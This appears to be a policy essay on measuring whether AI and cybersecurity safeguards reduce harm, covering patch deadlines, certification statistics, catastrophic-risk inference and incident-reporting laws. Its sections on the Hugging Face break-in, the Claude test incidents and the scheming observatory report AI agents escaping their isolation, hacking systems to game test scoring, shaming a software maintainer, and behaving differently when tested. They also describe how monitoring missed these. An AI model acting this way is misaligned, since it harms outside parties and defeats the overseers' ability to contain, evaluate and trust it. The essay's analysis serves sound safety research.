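In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when directed to. The company judged a broad release unwise and instead gave access to a limited consortium called Project Glasswing, as Sistany describes. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed in its own tests that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, although the target networks were poorly defended.

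Glasswing combines restricted release with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells a program's maintainers about a flaw and gives them time to fix it before publishing. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings in May. When VulnCheck reported on the first half of the year, it could trace 126 of them to published flaws, and attackers had exploited one of those. VulnCheck concluded that the dangers of AI discovering flaws had been overhyped relative to the evidence.

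However, a successful safeguard might also result in only one exploited flaw. Few attacks would follow if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, if the flaws never attracted attackers, or if most were still secret and unfixed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how many findings were genuine, how many had patches, and how many users had installed the patches. They would also need to estimate what attackers would have done with Mythos, and how much more defenders would have fixed if everyone had been given access. Restricted release also offers no protection from a developer's own systems, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from an internal test in July 2026.

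Sistany proposes measuring remediation coverage, the share of identified flaws that have been fixed when a company releases a product. This would show what proportion of known flaws the company chose to ship. But a company could improve its score by searching less thoroughly, so Sistany wants each figure published with a description of the search. Even after a thorough search, a score of 90% may overstate how secure the product is. Companies tend to start with the flaws that are cheapest to fix, and the expensive ones that remain often lie deep in the product's design, where they can be especially valuable to attackers.

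### Do patch deadlines work?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since November 2021. Federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a set date. The rule is unusually easy to study because private organisations face the same flaws and see the same warnings but are not bound by the deadlines.

For *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), the security firm Bitsight used internet scans to track about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue across more than a million organisations. On average, organisations fixed 40% of these flaws by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than others to meet the deadline, although Bitsight's press release gives 56%. If the 63% compares the shares of flaws fixed on time, agencies fixed about 65% by the deadline.

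Edwards credits the directive with the difference, but there are no figures from before it began. Agencies may already have been faster, because an earlier CISA directive had set requirements for fixing internet-facing systems, the only ones Bitsight can observe. On the other hand, private firms that followed the catalogue voluntarily would have narrowed the gap and made the directive look less effective than it was.

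The study also found that half of detected cases of listed flaws were fixed within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. This is weaker evidence of the catalogue's effect. CISA lists only flaws that attackers are using and that have a remedy, so organisations had good reason to fix them sooner even without the listing.

These results all concern patching rather than harm. A deadline can prevent only the attacks that come after the patch, and CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of attempted exploitation. By then, intruders may already be in some victims' systems, and installing the patch will not necessarily remove them. To evaluate harm, researchers would have to compare the number of break-ins through listed flaws per vulnerable system at agencies with the number at similar organisations.

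More recent data suggest that defenders are falling behind. Sistany cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, while the median time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Over the same period, the number of cases to fix grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, according to the security firm Qualys. If Verizon's percentages apply to those cases, defenders fixed about 137 million in 2025, up from 112 million, but the number left unfixed more than doubled. An evaluator who looked only at the falling share might miss the increase in fixes and conclude that defenders had become careless.

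CISA replaced its deadlines for fixing software flaws in June 2026. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone low-risk ones, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack (CISA, 2026). The tightest deadline is three days. In certain cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch.

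The new directive allows a better study than the old one. Researchers could compare the change in break-ins at agencies with the change at similar organisations outside government, separately for flaws whose deadlines became shorter and flaws whose deadlines became longer. Cloud companies that serve the government are a third group, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them, gave them until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules. They have known this since June, though, so some may have changed early.

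Changes in reporting could still distort the results. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Recorded exploitation may therefore rise in late 2026 even if attacks do not. The comparison would remain valid only if the extra reports affected the groups equally.

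### The claim that certified firms make 92% fewer insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. The basic certificate relies on a self-assessment that an outside body checks, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. The scheme is voluntary for most organisations but compulsory for some government contracts.

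The best-known statistic about Cyber Essentials comes from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. Its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) reported that organisations with the controls made 92% fewer insurance claims. In October 2024, Clark, the minister for cyber security, cited the figure in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme improves security. An NCSC leaflet presents it under the heading "92% More resilient".

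*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an article by NCSC official Anne W, attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. IASME's announcement does not give the number of claims or policies, or describe the comparison group. An earlier version of the statistic, 80%, was based on claims in 2022 and compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy.

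That comparison may not be fair, because certified firms get the policy free with certification, while uncertified firms presumably bought it. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the policy is available to British organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify their whole business and opt in. It covers losses up to £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically. Firms that pay for insurance may expect more trouble and be more likely to remember the policy when something goes wrong. Some certified firms also have better cover elsewhere and would claim on that instead.

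Certified firms may also have been more careful before they were certified, a selection effect that also complicates the studies of AI medical devices. CyberSmart reports that only 1.4% of firms with fewer than ten staff held a certificate in the year to June 2026, compared with about 52% of large employers. A firm that small that seeks certification is therefore unlikely to be typical of its size.

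The 92% combines all these influences:

ratio of claims = prior difference in risk × difference in willingness to claim × effect of certification

A 92% reduction in insurance claims means that certified firms claimed at 0.08 times the rate of uncertified firms. Suppose certified firms would have had half as many incidents even without the scheme, and were half as likely to claim for each one. Certification would then have to multiply incidents by 0.32, a 68% reduction, to produce the 0.08 ratio. If the first two factors were both 0.3 instead of 0.5, the reduction would be only 11%. These values are invented, but without data on the two factors, the insurance figure is compatible with either a very large effect or a small one.

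Survey data seem to point the other way. In earlier research by the firm Britain Thinks, 50% of certified organisations said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of those never certified. Certified firms may notice more attacks, and firms that expect attacks may be keener to get certified, so certification probably did not double the number of attacks.

### What the government's evaluation established

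The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the scheme's controls protected them against common threats, and 85% thought the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. These answers show that users value the scheme, but they are poor evidence that it protects them, since uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security.

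The evaluators did not measure whether certification reduced successful attacks. They considered this extremely difficult because attacks may be rare and organisations may not disclose them. They also could not match the certified and uncertified organisations in detail. Many certified organisations received the survey through the companies that had assessed them, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations contacted by telephone took part.

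The evaluation does cite technical evidence that the controls work. In a 2015 study, the controls countered 99% of a sample of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could reach through the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully countered 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly countered another 29%. But the effect of the controls differs from the effect of the certificate, just as fire-resistant construction had a larger effect than the law requiring it. When asked how fully they would have adopted each control without certification, users gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, the scheme changed little for them.

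They may have judged themselves too generously. One large company told the evaluators that, without the scheme, it would not have been monitoring 500 to 600 outdated machines. The government has no records that would settle the matter. In *Cybercrime*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2025) acknowledges that the government does not know which certified organisations had reported an incident in the previous year. In the same answer, the minister cites the 92% as a reason for confidence.

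National totals cannot settle the question either. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. If certified organisations faced average risks, even a true 92% reduction in their incidents would have lowered the national total by less than 1%.

### A fairer test of certification

Contract rules could remove some of the self-selection. In the government's survey, 35% of certified organisations said they first joined mainly because a government contract required it. Researchers could compare firms that narrowly won such contracts with firms that narrowly lost them, as long as the losers had not certified in order to bid. IASME cites a similar case, in which the wealth manager St James's Place made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory across its network of partner firms and reported about 80% fewer security incidents.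 Partners could not choose whether to take part, so self-selection is less of a problem than in the insurance data, but there was no comparison group.

A randomised trial would be better still. The government has already run a programme that could have included one, paying for 311 small organisations in vulnerable sectors to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. If such a programme had more eligible applicants than places, it could allocate the places by lottery and give all the applicants, whether or not they won a place, the same insurance and reminders about how to claim.

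If 2% of uncertified firms made a claim each year and certification cut that by the official figure of 92%, the trial would need only about 500 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Detecting a 50% reduction would take about 2,300 in each. Researchers would also need to check both groups' systems for break-ins, because certified firms may be better at noticing them.

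## Catastrophic harm from frontier models: judging safeguards before any event

A trial of security certification could work because every year some firms make insurance claims, which researchers can count. But as far as anyone knows, no frontier model has caused mass deaths or permanently escaped human control, so researchers cannot compare the rate of catastrophe with and without a safeguard. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as near misses, tests and expert judgement.

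### What zero events show

If a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After three years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is an average of one catastrophe a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is 63%. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

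| Annual chance of a catastrophe | Chance of three quiet years | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 63% | 5% | Under 0.01% |

Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 10% without a working safeguard and 1% with one. Someone who initially thinks a safeguard is 50% likely to work should raise that to only 57% after three years without a catastrophe.

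Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe put the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per conversation at about three in a billion, which still allows about three catastrophes in the next billion. The conversations also aren't independent, because every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses.

The bound also holds only if the danger stays constant. If the expected number of catastrophes doubled every year, three years without one would be compatible with an expected number as high as 3.4 in the fourth. And if no model could cause a catastrophe during those three years, they provide no evidence about a fourth year in which one could.

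In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that AI capabilities at the company were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the estimate refers to scores on well-specified tests, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to help from AI itself. Danger need not rise as fast as test scores. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

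### How a few events can dominate the total

Suppose AI incidents kill 1,000 people every year, and there is also a 1% annual chance of an event that kills a million. That risk adds an average of 10,000 deaths a year, ten times the ordinary toll, but in 99 years out of 100 the records contain only the 1,000. A standard that halved the ordinary deaths would save 500 lives a year, and the drop would be visible in the records. Cutting the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% would save twice as many lives on average, but almost certainly nobody would see a difference.

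Mean severity is hard to estimate even when some large events are on record. The Pareto distribution is a common model for losses with rare extremes. With an exponent of 1.2, the worst 1% of events would cause about 46% of all harm. More than a third of databases with 100 incidents would contain none of those events, and their average severity would be much lower than the true mean.

### Why there has been no catastrophe

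Safeguards may have prevented a catastrophe, but there are other possible explanations. Models may not have been capable of causing one, nobody may have tried, or something may have happened without anyone noticing. The annual risk depends on three of these factors:

risk = chance of a serious attempt × chance that the model is capable enough × chance that safeguards fail

An attempt to cause catastrophic harm could come from a person or from the model itself. In an invented example, the chance of an attempt is 10%, the chance that the model is capable enough is 1 in 1,000, and safeguards fail half the time, so the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. Without safeguards it would be 1 in 10,000, and the record of harm would almost certainly look the same. If the chance that the model is capable enough rose to one half, the risk with the same safeguards would be 1 in 40.

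Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses such factors separately. On misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it would very likely have noticed any severe, pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

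In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

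The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. If the reviewers are right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk may not stay low as capabilities grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

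Limited capability is a less reassuring explanation for the absence of a catastrophe when people misuse models deliberately. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refers to concerning results in trials of how much the company's models help with biology, and says it has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. So some people have probably tried. But blocking an attempt prevents a catastrophe only if the attempt would otherwise have succeeded, and making a weapon takes much more than getting answers from a chatbot.

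According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous use. If no attack came through the gap in that time, screening cannot be the reason, but the classifiers may still have deterred people who assumed they were working.

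Early steps towards an event that kills thousands of people are easier to miss than the event itself, though AI's part in the event could also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in July. It found the fourth, which had happened in January, only in August, among transcripts that the first scan had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

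### The break-in at Hugging Face

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe, and a precursor is one that resembles an early step towards it. Both are more common than catastrophes, so researchers can count them and try to estimate the risk:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor escalates

The chance of escalation is the harder part to estimate. An example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws with reduced safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant to keep its AI agents isolated, but they found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test.

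*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company did not know whose agents were responsible when it published the disclosure on 16 July.

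OpenAI had seen warning signs earlier. In late May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

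This is strong evidence that OpenAI's containment failed. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards on released models, because the test did not use all of those safeguards. The inquiry by METR and Redwood also did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

Experts disagree about how close the incident came to something worse. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks it followed almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over, according to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that they acted of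 their own volition, though its authors, who say they are not AI experts, still see cause for concern. One incident cannot show how often similar ones would escalate.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, grades precursors instead of estimating that chance. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the summer's incidents at level 2. The grades can show whether precursors are becoming more serious, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

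A fall in the number of such incidents would also be hard to interpret. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. Fewer break-ins could therefore reflect less exposure rather than better safeguards. A company would also find fewer if it searched its transcripts less carefully. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

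### Incidents collected from X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks smaller precursors of catastrophic harm. The observatory has recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the observatory's method, using data from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

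Researchers searched the social network X for posts about AI misbehaviour that included an image or a link to a chat. A language model filtered 3.4 million posts down to 183,420. A second model scored these out of 9 for evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) or related behaviour. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

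| Score out of 9 | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

None of the incidents was catastrophic. In the one that scored 8, an agent submitted code to a popular software library and, when a maintainer rejected it, published a blog post shaming him. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter scorer would have excluded most of them. The researchers checked the scoring model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other.

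Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole increase. But neither figure measures how much people used AI agents. If use tripled, incidents per use rose by about 60%, and if it grew fivefold, they did not rise. Users may also have become better at recognising misbehaviour and saving the evidence.

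The observatory considers its 2026 figure an undercount because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and posted about on X. Most of the posts come from software developers. The method is also least likely to find incidents in which a model successfully hides what it is doing, which matter most for catastrophic risk. It can show that models sometimes misbehave outside laboratories, but not how often that misbehaviour could lead to a catastrophe.

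### Why a better test score may not mean less risk

Tests can directly measure how often a safeguard fails. A developer can run the same test with the safeguard on and off. This provides a counterfactual for the test, but not for what happens after release.

A model may score better on a test without becoming safer elsewhere. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that models may also behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

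The test may also measure the wrong thing. Ryan reports that Anthropic warned a model can score well by refusing every question about self-harm, even though people in crisis need help.

An average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from persistent misuse. Suppose a safeguard's failure rate falls from 5% to 1%. Someone who makes one attempt is then a fifth as likely to succeed, but for someone who makes 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from almost 100% to 95%. Suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts could reduce this risk much more, without changing the measured failure rate.

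Even an accurate score does not account for growth in capability. If a safeguard fails half as often but each failure can do three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half. Capability tests also cannot measure further growth once models score close to full marks. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, this has happened to the company's best task-based tests for automated research.

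### Expert estimates

Experts can weigh all this evidence together, but nobody can check their estimates against outcomes. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. According to Mother Jones, he also sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. Most people in the AI safety community expect such extreme risks to be a few years away, and critics dispute many of the community's premises.

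Three years without a catastrophe would not discredit a forecast of 10% annual risk, or one of 1%. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it appears if they belong to the same small community and rely on the same few reports, some of them heavily redacted.

To evaluate a safeguard, an expert would need to estimate the risk both with and without it. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds is for a world that takes few precautions. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but he gives no number for that case, so we can't tell from his estimate how much those responses would reduce the risk.

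### Is capability a usable measure of hazard?

Regulators who cannot observe the risk can use capability as a stand-in. Many policies already do, often measuring it roughly by the computing power behind a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues against relying on capability. It analysed reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability. Many of the incidents involved single-purpose systems, and CSET warns that focusing on powerful models neglects harm from the careless design and use of weaker ones.

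The finding is a good reason not to exempt weaker systems from safety rules, but we can learn little from it about catastrophes. The database contains none, so it can't show whether more capable systems are more likely to cause one. It also doesn't record how much each system is used, so a widely used simple system can look more dangerous than a powerful one with few users.

Some catastrophes require a capable model. A model that cannot find new software flaws could not have carried out the Hugging Face break-in as OpenAI describes it. But the incident also depended on reduced safeguards and weaknesses in OpenAI's own network. Capability is therefore a better guide to how bad an event could be than to how often harmful events will happen. Tests of specific dangerous skills should also be a better measure of capability than computing power.

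### Acting on predictions or waiting for harm

Waiting for observed harm has some advantages. California wrote its wildfire codes after the Oakland fire, when it was clearer how houses burned. Researchers could later count the houses that survived. Rules based on predictions may target the wrong danger, and if no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether they were necessary. Breakthrough Journal argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than many forecasters believe. It still accepts that developers and governments must deal with the real risks.

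The first AI catastrophe could be far larger than the Oakland fire, and some of its effects might be irreversible. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they need to. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed some training to improve safety. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is not yet mature enough to support proper standards, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence.

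Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which cannot be estimated from the historical record. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. If the annual risk is 1%, the precaution prevents an average of $25 billion of damage a year, more than it costs. If the risk is 0.1%, it prevents only $2.5 billion a year and isn't worth the money. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is at least 97% in both cases, so waiting another three years would probably not settle which figure is right.

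Precautions triggered by precursors do not require agreement on that probability, and they can be much less burdensome. For example, a developer could commit in advance to pausing any training run or test in which an agent gains unauthorised internet access. This rule would have paused training at OpenAI in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and delayed some research.

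## The data needed to attribute changes in harm

Catastrophes may stay too rare to count, but for more common AI harms the main obstacle is missing data. Researchers could estimate the effect of many standards if companies recorded a few more facts about each harmful event and measured how much people used their systems. None of the main AI incident-reporting laws requires all of this information.

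### A minimum record

Seven items of data would usually be enough. The table shows an invented entry for hospital triage software, which helps nurses decide which patients to treat first.

| Item | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | 3 March 2027, reported 20 March | Before-and-after comparisons, and correcting for late reports |
| Severity on a fixed scale | Level 3 of 5: extra treatment, no lasting injury | Mean severity |
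| System and version | Triage model 4.2 | Separating the standard's effect from that of a new model |
| Safeguards in force | A nurse confirms every low-priority rating | Comparing systems with and without the safeguard |
| Whether the standard applied | Yes, since 1 January 2027 | Comparing covered and uncovered systems, to estimate the counterfactual |
| Exposure | 41,000 decisions with version 4.2 in March | Exposure, and the harm rate |
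| How the event was found | Nurse's report | The reporting rate |

Exposure covers a month of use rather than a single event, so companies would report it separately, broken down by version and by whether the standard applied. The figure has to include uses in which nothing went wrong, just as the wildfire study had to include the houses that survived.

The data need separate entries for the safeguards in force and the standard, because some companies adopt safeguards that no rule requires and others ignore rules that apply to them. Comparing systems with and without a safeguard estimates the safeguard's effect. To estimate the standard's effect, researchers should compare all the companies it covers, including those that break it, with companies it doesn't cover. The two effects can be quite different, as with California's wildfire codes.

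Knowing how each event was discovered helps show when a rise in recorded events comes from better detection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

With two separate ways of finding events, we can also estimate how many both have missed. Suppose monitors find 100 harmful events in a month, users report 80, and 40 events are on both lists. Users therefore reported 40% of the events that the monitors found. If they reported the same share of all events, their 80 reports imply a total of 200. The two lists together contain 140 events, so the reporting rate is 70%. Ecologists use much the same method to count wild animals. It underestimates the total if conspicuous events tend to be on both lists, which seems likely for AI.

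Other industries can achieve high reporting rates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

Companies also need a rule for counting repeated failures. When the same fault harms many people, it could count as one incident or as many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If companies recorded each harmful use separately, with a shared label for the fault, analysts could count either way.

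### Outputs, decisions or patients

Exposure is hard to define, and the number of companies using a system is a poor substitute for the number of times it could do harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

Santoro describes three possible units for health care. The smallest is the model output, which is any prediction, score or alert, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs. The next is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter, which counts if an AI system was active at any point.

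The choice can reverse the apparent trend. In this invented hospital, the software starts running extra background checks in year 2, and clinicians never see most of the results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 12 | 15 | +25% |
| Model outputs | 2 million | 4 million | +100% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 30,000 | 36,000 | +20% |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |
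| Events per million outputs | 6.0 | 3.75 | −38% |
| Events per 10,000 decisions | 4.0 | 4.2 | +4% |
| Events per 10,000 encounters | 12 | 15 | +25% |

Chance could easily explain a rise from 12 events to 15, but the three rates would diverge in the same way if every number were a hundred times larger.

The best unit depends on what the standard is supposed to change. Decisions are a sensible unit for a rule about the accuracy of recommendations. A rule against needless alerts works partly by reducing the number of outputs, so dividing by encounters would be better than dividing by outputs, which would hide some of the benefit. A company can also easily lower its rate per output by making the software produce more harmless outputs.

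Practical problems limit the choice. Hospital systems can rarely trace an injury to one AI output among hundreds. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment.

Santoro also wants the counts broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, mainly to reveal unfair treatment. The breakdown would also help with attribution, because if a hospital begins using the software on sicker patients, the overall rate of harm may rise even though the rate for each kind of patient stays the same. Even with a perfectly measured rate, showing that AI caused the harm would require a comparison with care that didn't involve AI.

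### What the EU collects

One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies must report a "serious incident", which means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition leaves out near misses.

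This reporting duty has probably not begun in practice. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced a draft reporting form, gave a start date of August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, the only systems the duty covers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Orrick does not mention the reporting duty separately, but the duty presumably has little effect until those rules start.

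The other duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and is already in force. The Commission has issued a separate form for incidents involving these models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the code and the Act's monitoring rules for high-risk systems both require companies to collect and analyse data after release, but neither specifies how to analyse them. Two companies could therefore both comply while measuring exposure in incompatible ways.

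Nobody has to combine or publish the EU's incident reports. The July changes may help a little, because the Commission's AI Office will receive the reports on systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

### What California and New York collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is supposed to produce evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as letting companies manage their own risks while the government checks their claims. The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

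Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
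- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last can occur without harm. The form for reporting an incident must ask for its date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. This guarantees only two of the seven items in the minimum record, the date and a rough idea of severity. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, appears legally free to ask for more.

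The first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymous, so readers won't be able to tell which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, justify major changes within 30 days, and release a report with each new model. Researchers could use these documents to work out which safeguards a company said it had on a given date, but they can't link those safeguards to incidents without knowing whose model was involved.

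New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of an incident and, according to IRMI, requires the same four items in a report. But developers have only 72 hours to report, starting when they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk. A developer might report a suspected incident to New York, later rule it out, and never report it to California, so the two states' counts could differ even though they cover the same models.

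| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers and deployers | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Threshold | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
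| Public data | None required | None required | Anonymous annual report from 2027 | Anonymous annual report from 2028 |
| Exposure | No set measure | No set measure | Not required | Not required |

New York could fill the last gap without a new law by adding a modest reporting requirement, a monthly count of each model's use. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state's financial regulator, which will house the new AI office, may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

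### Why a high threshold hides a fall in severity

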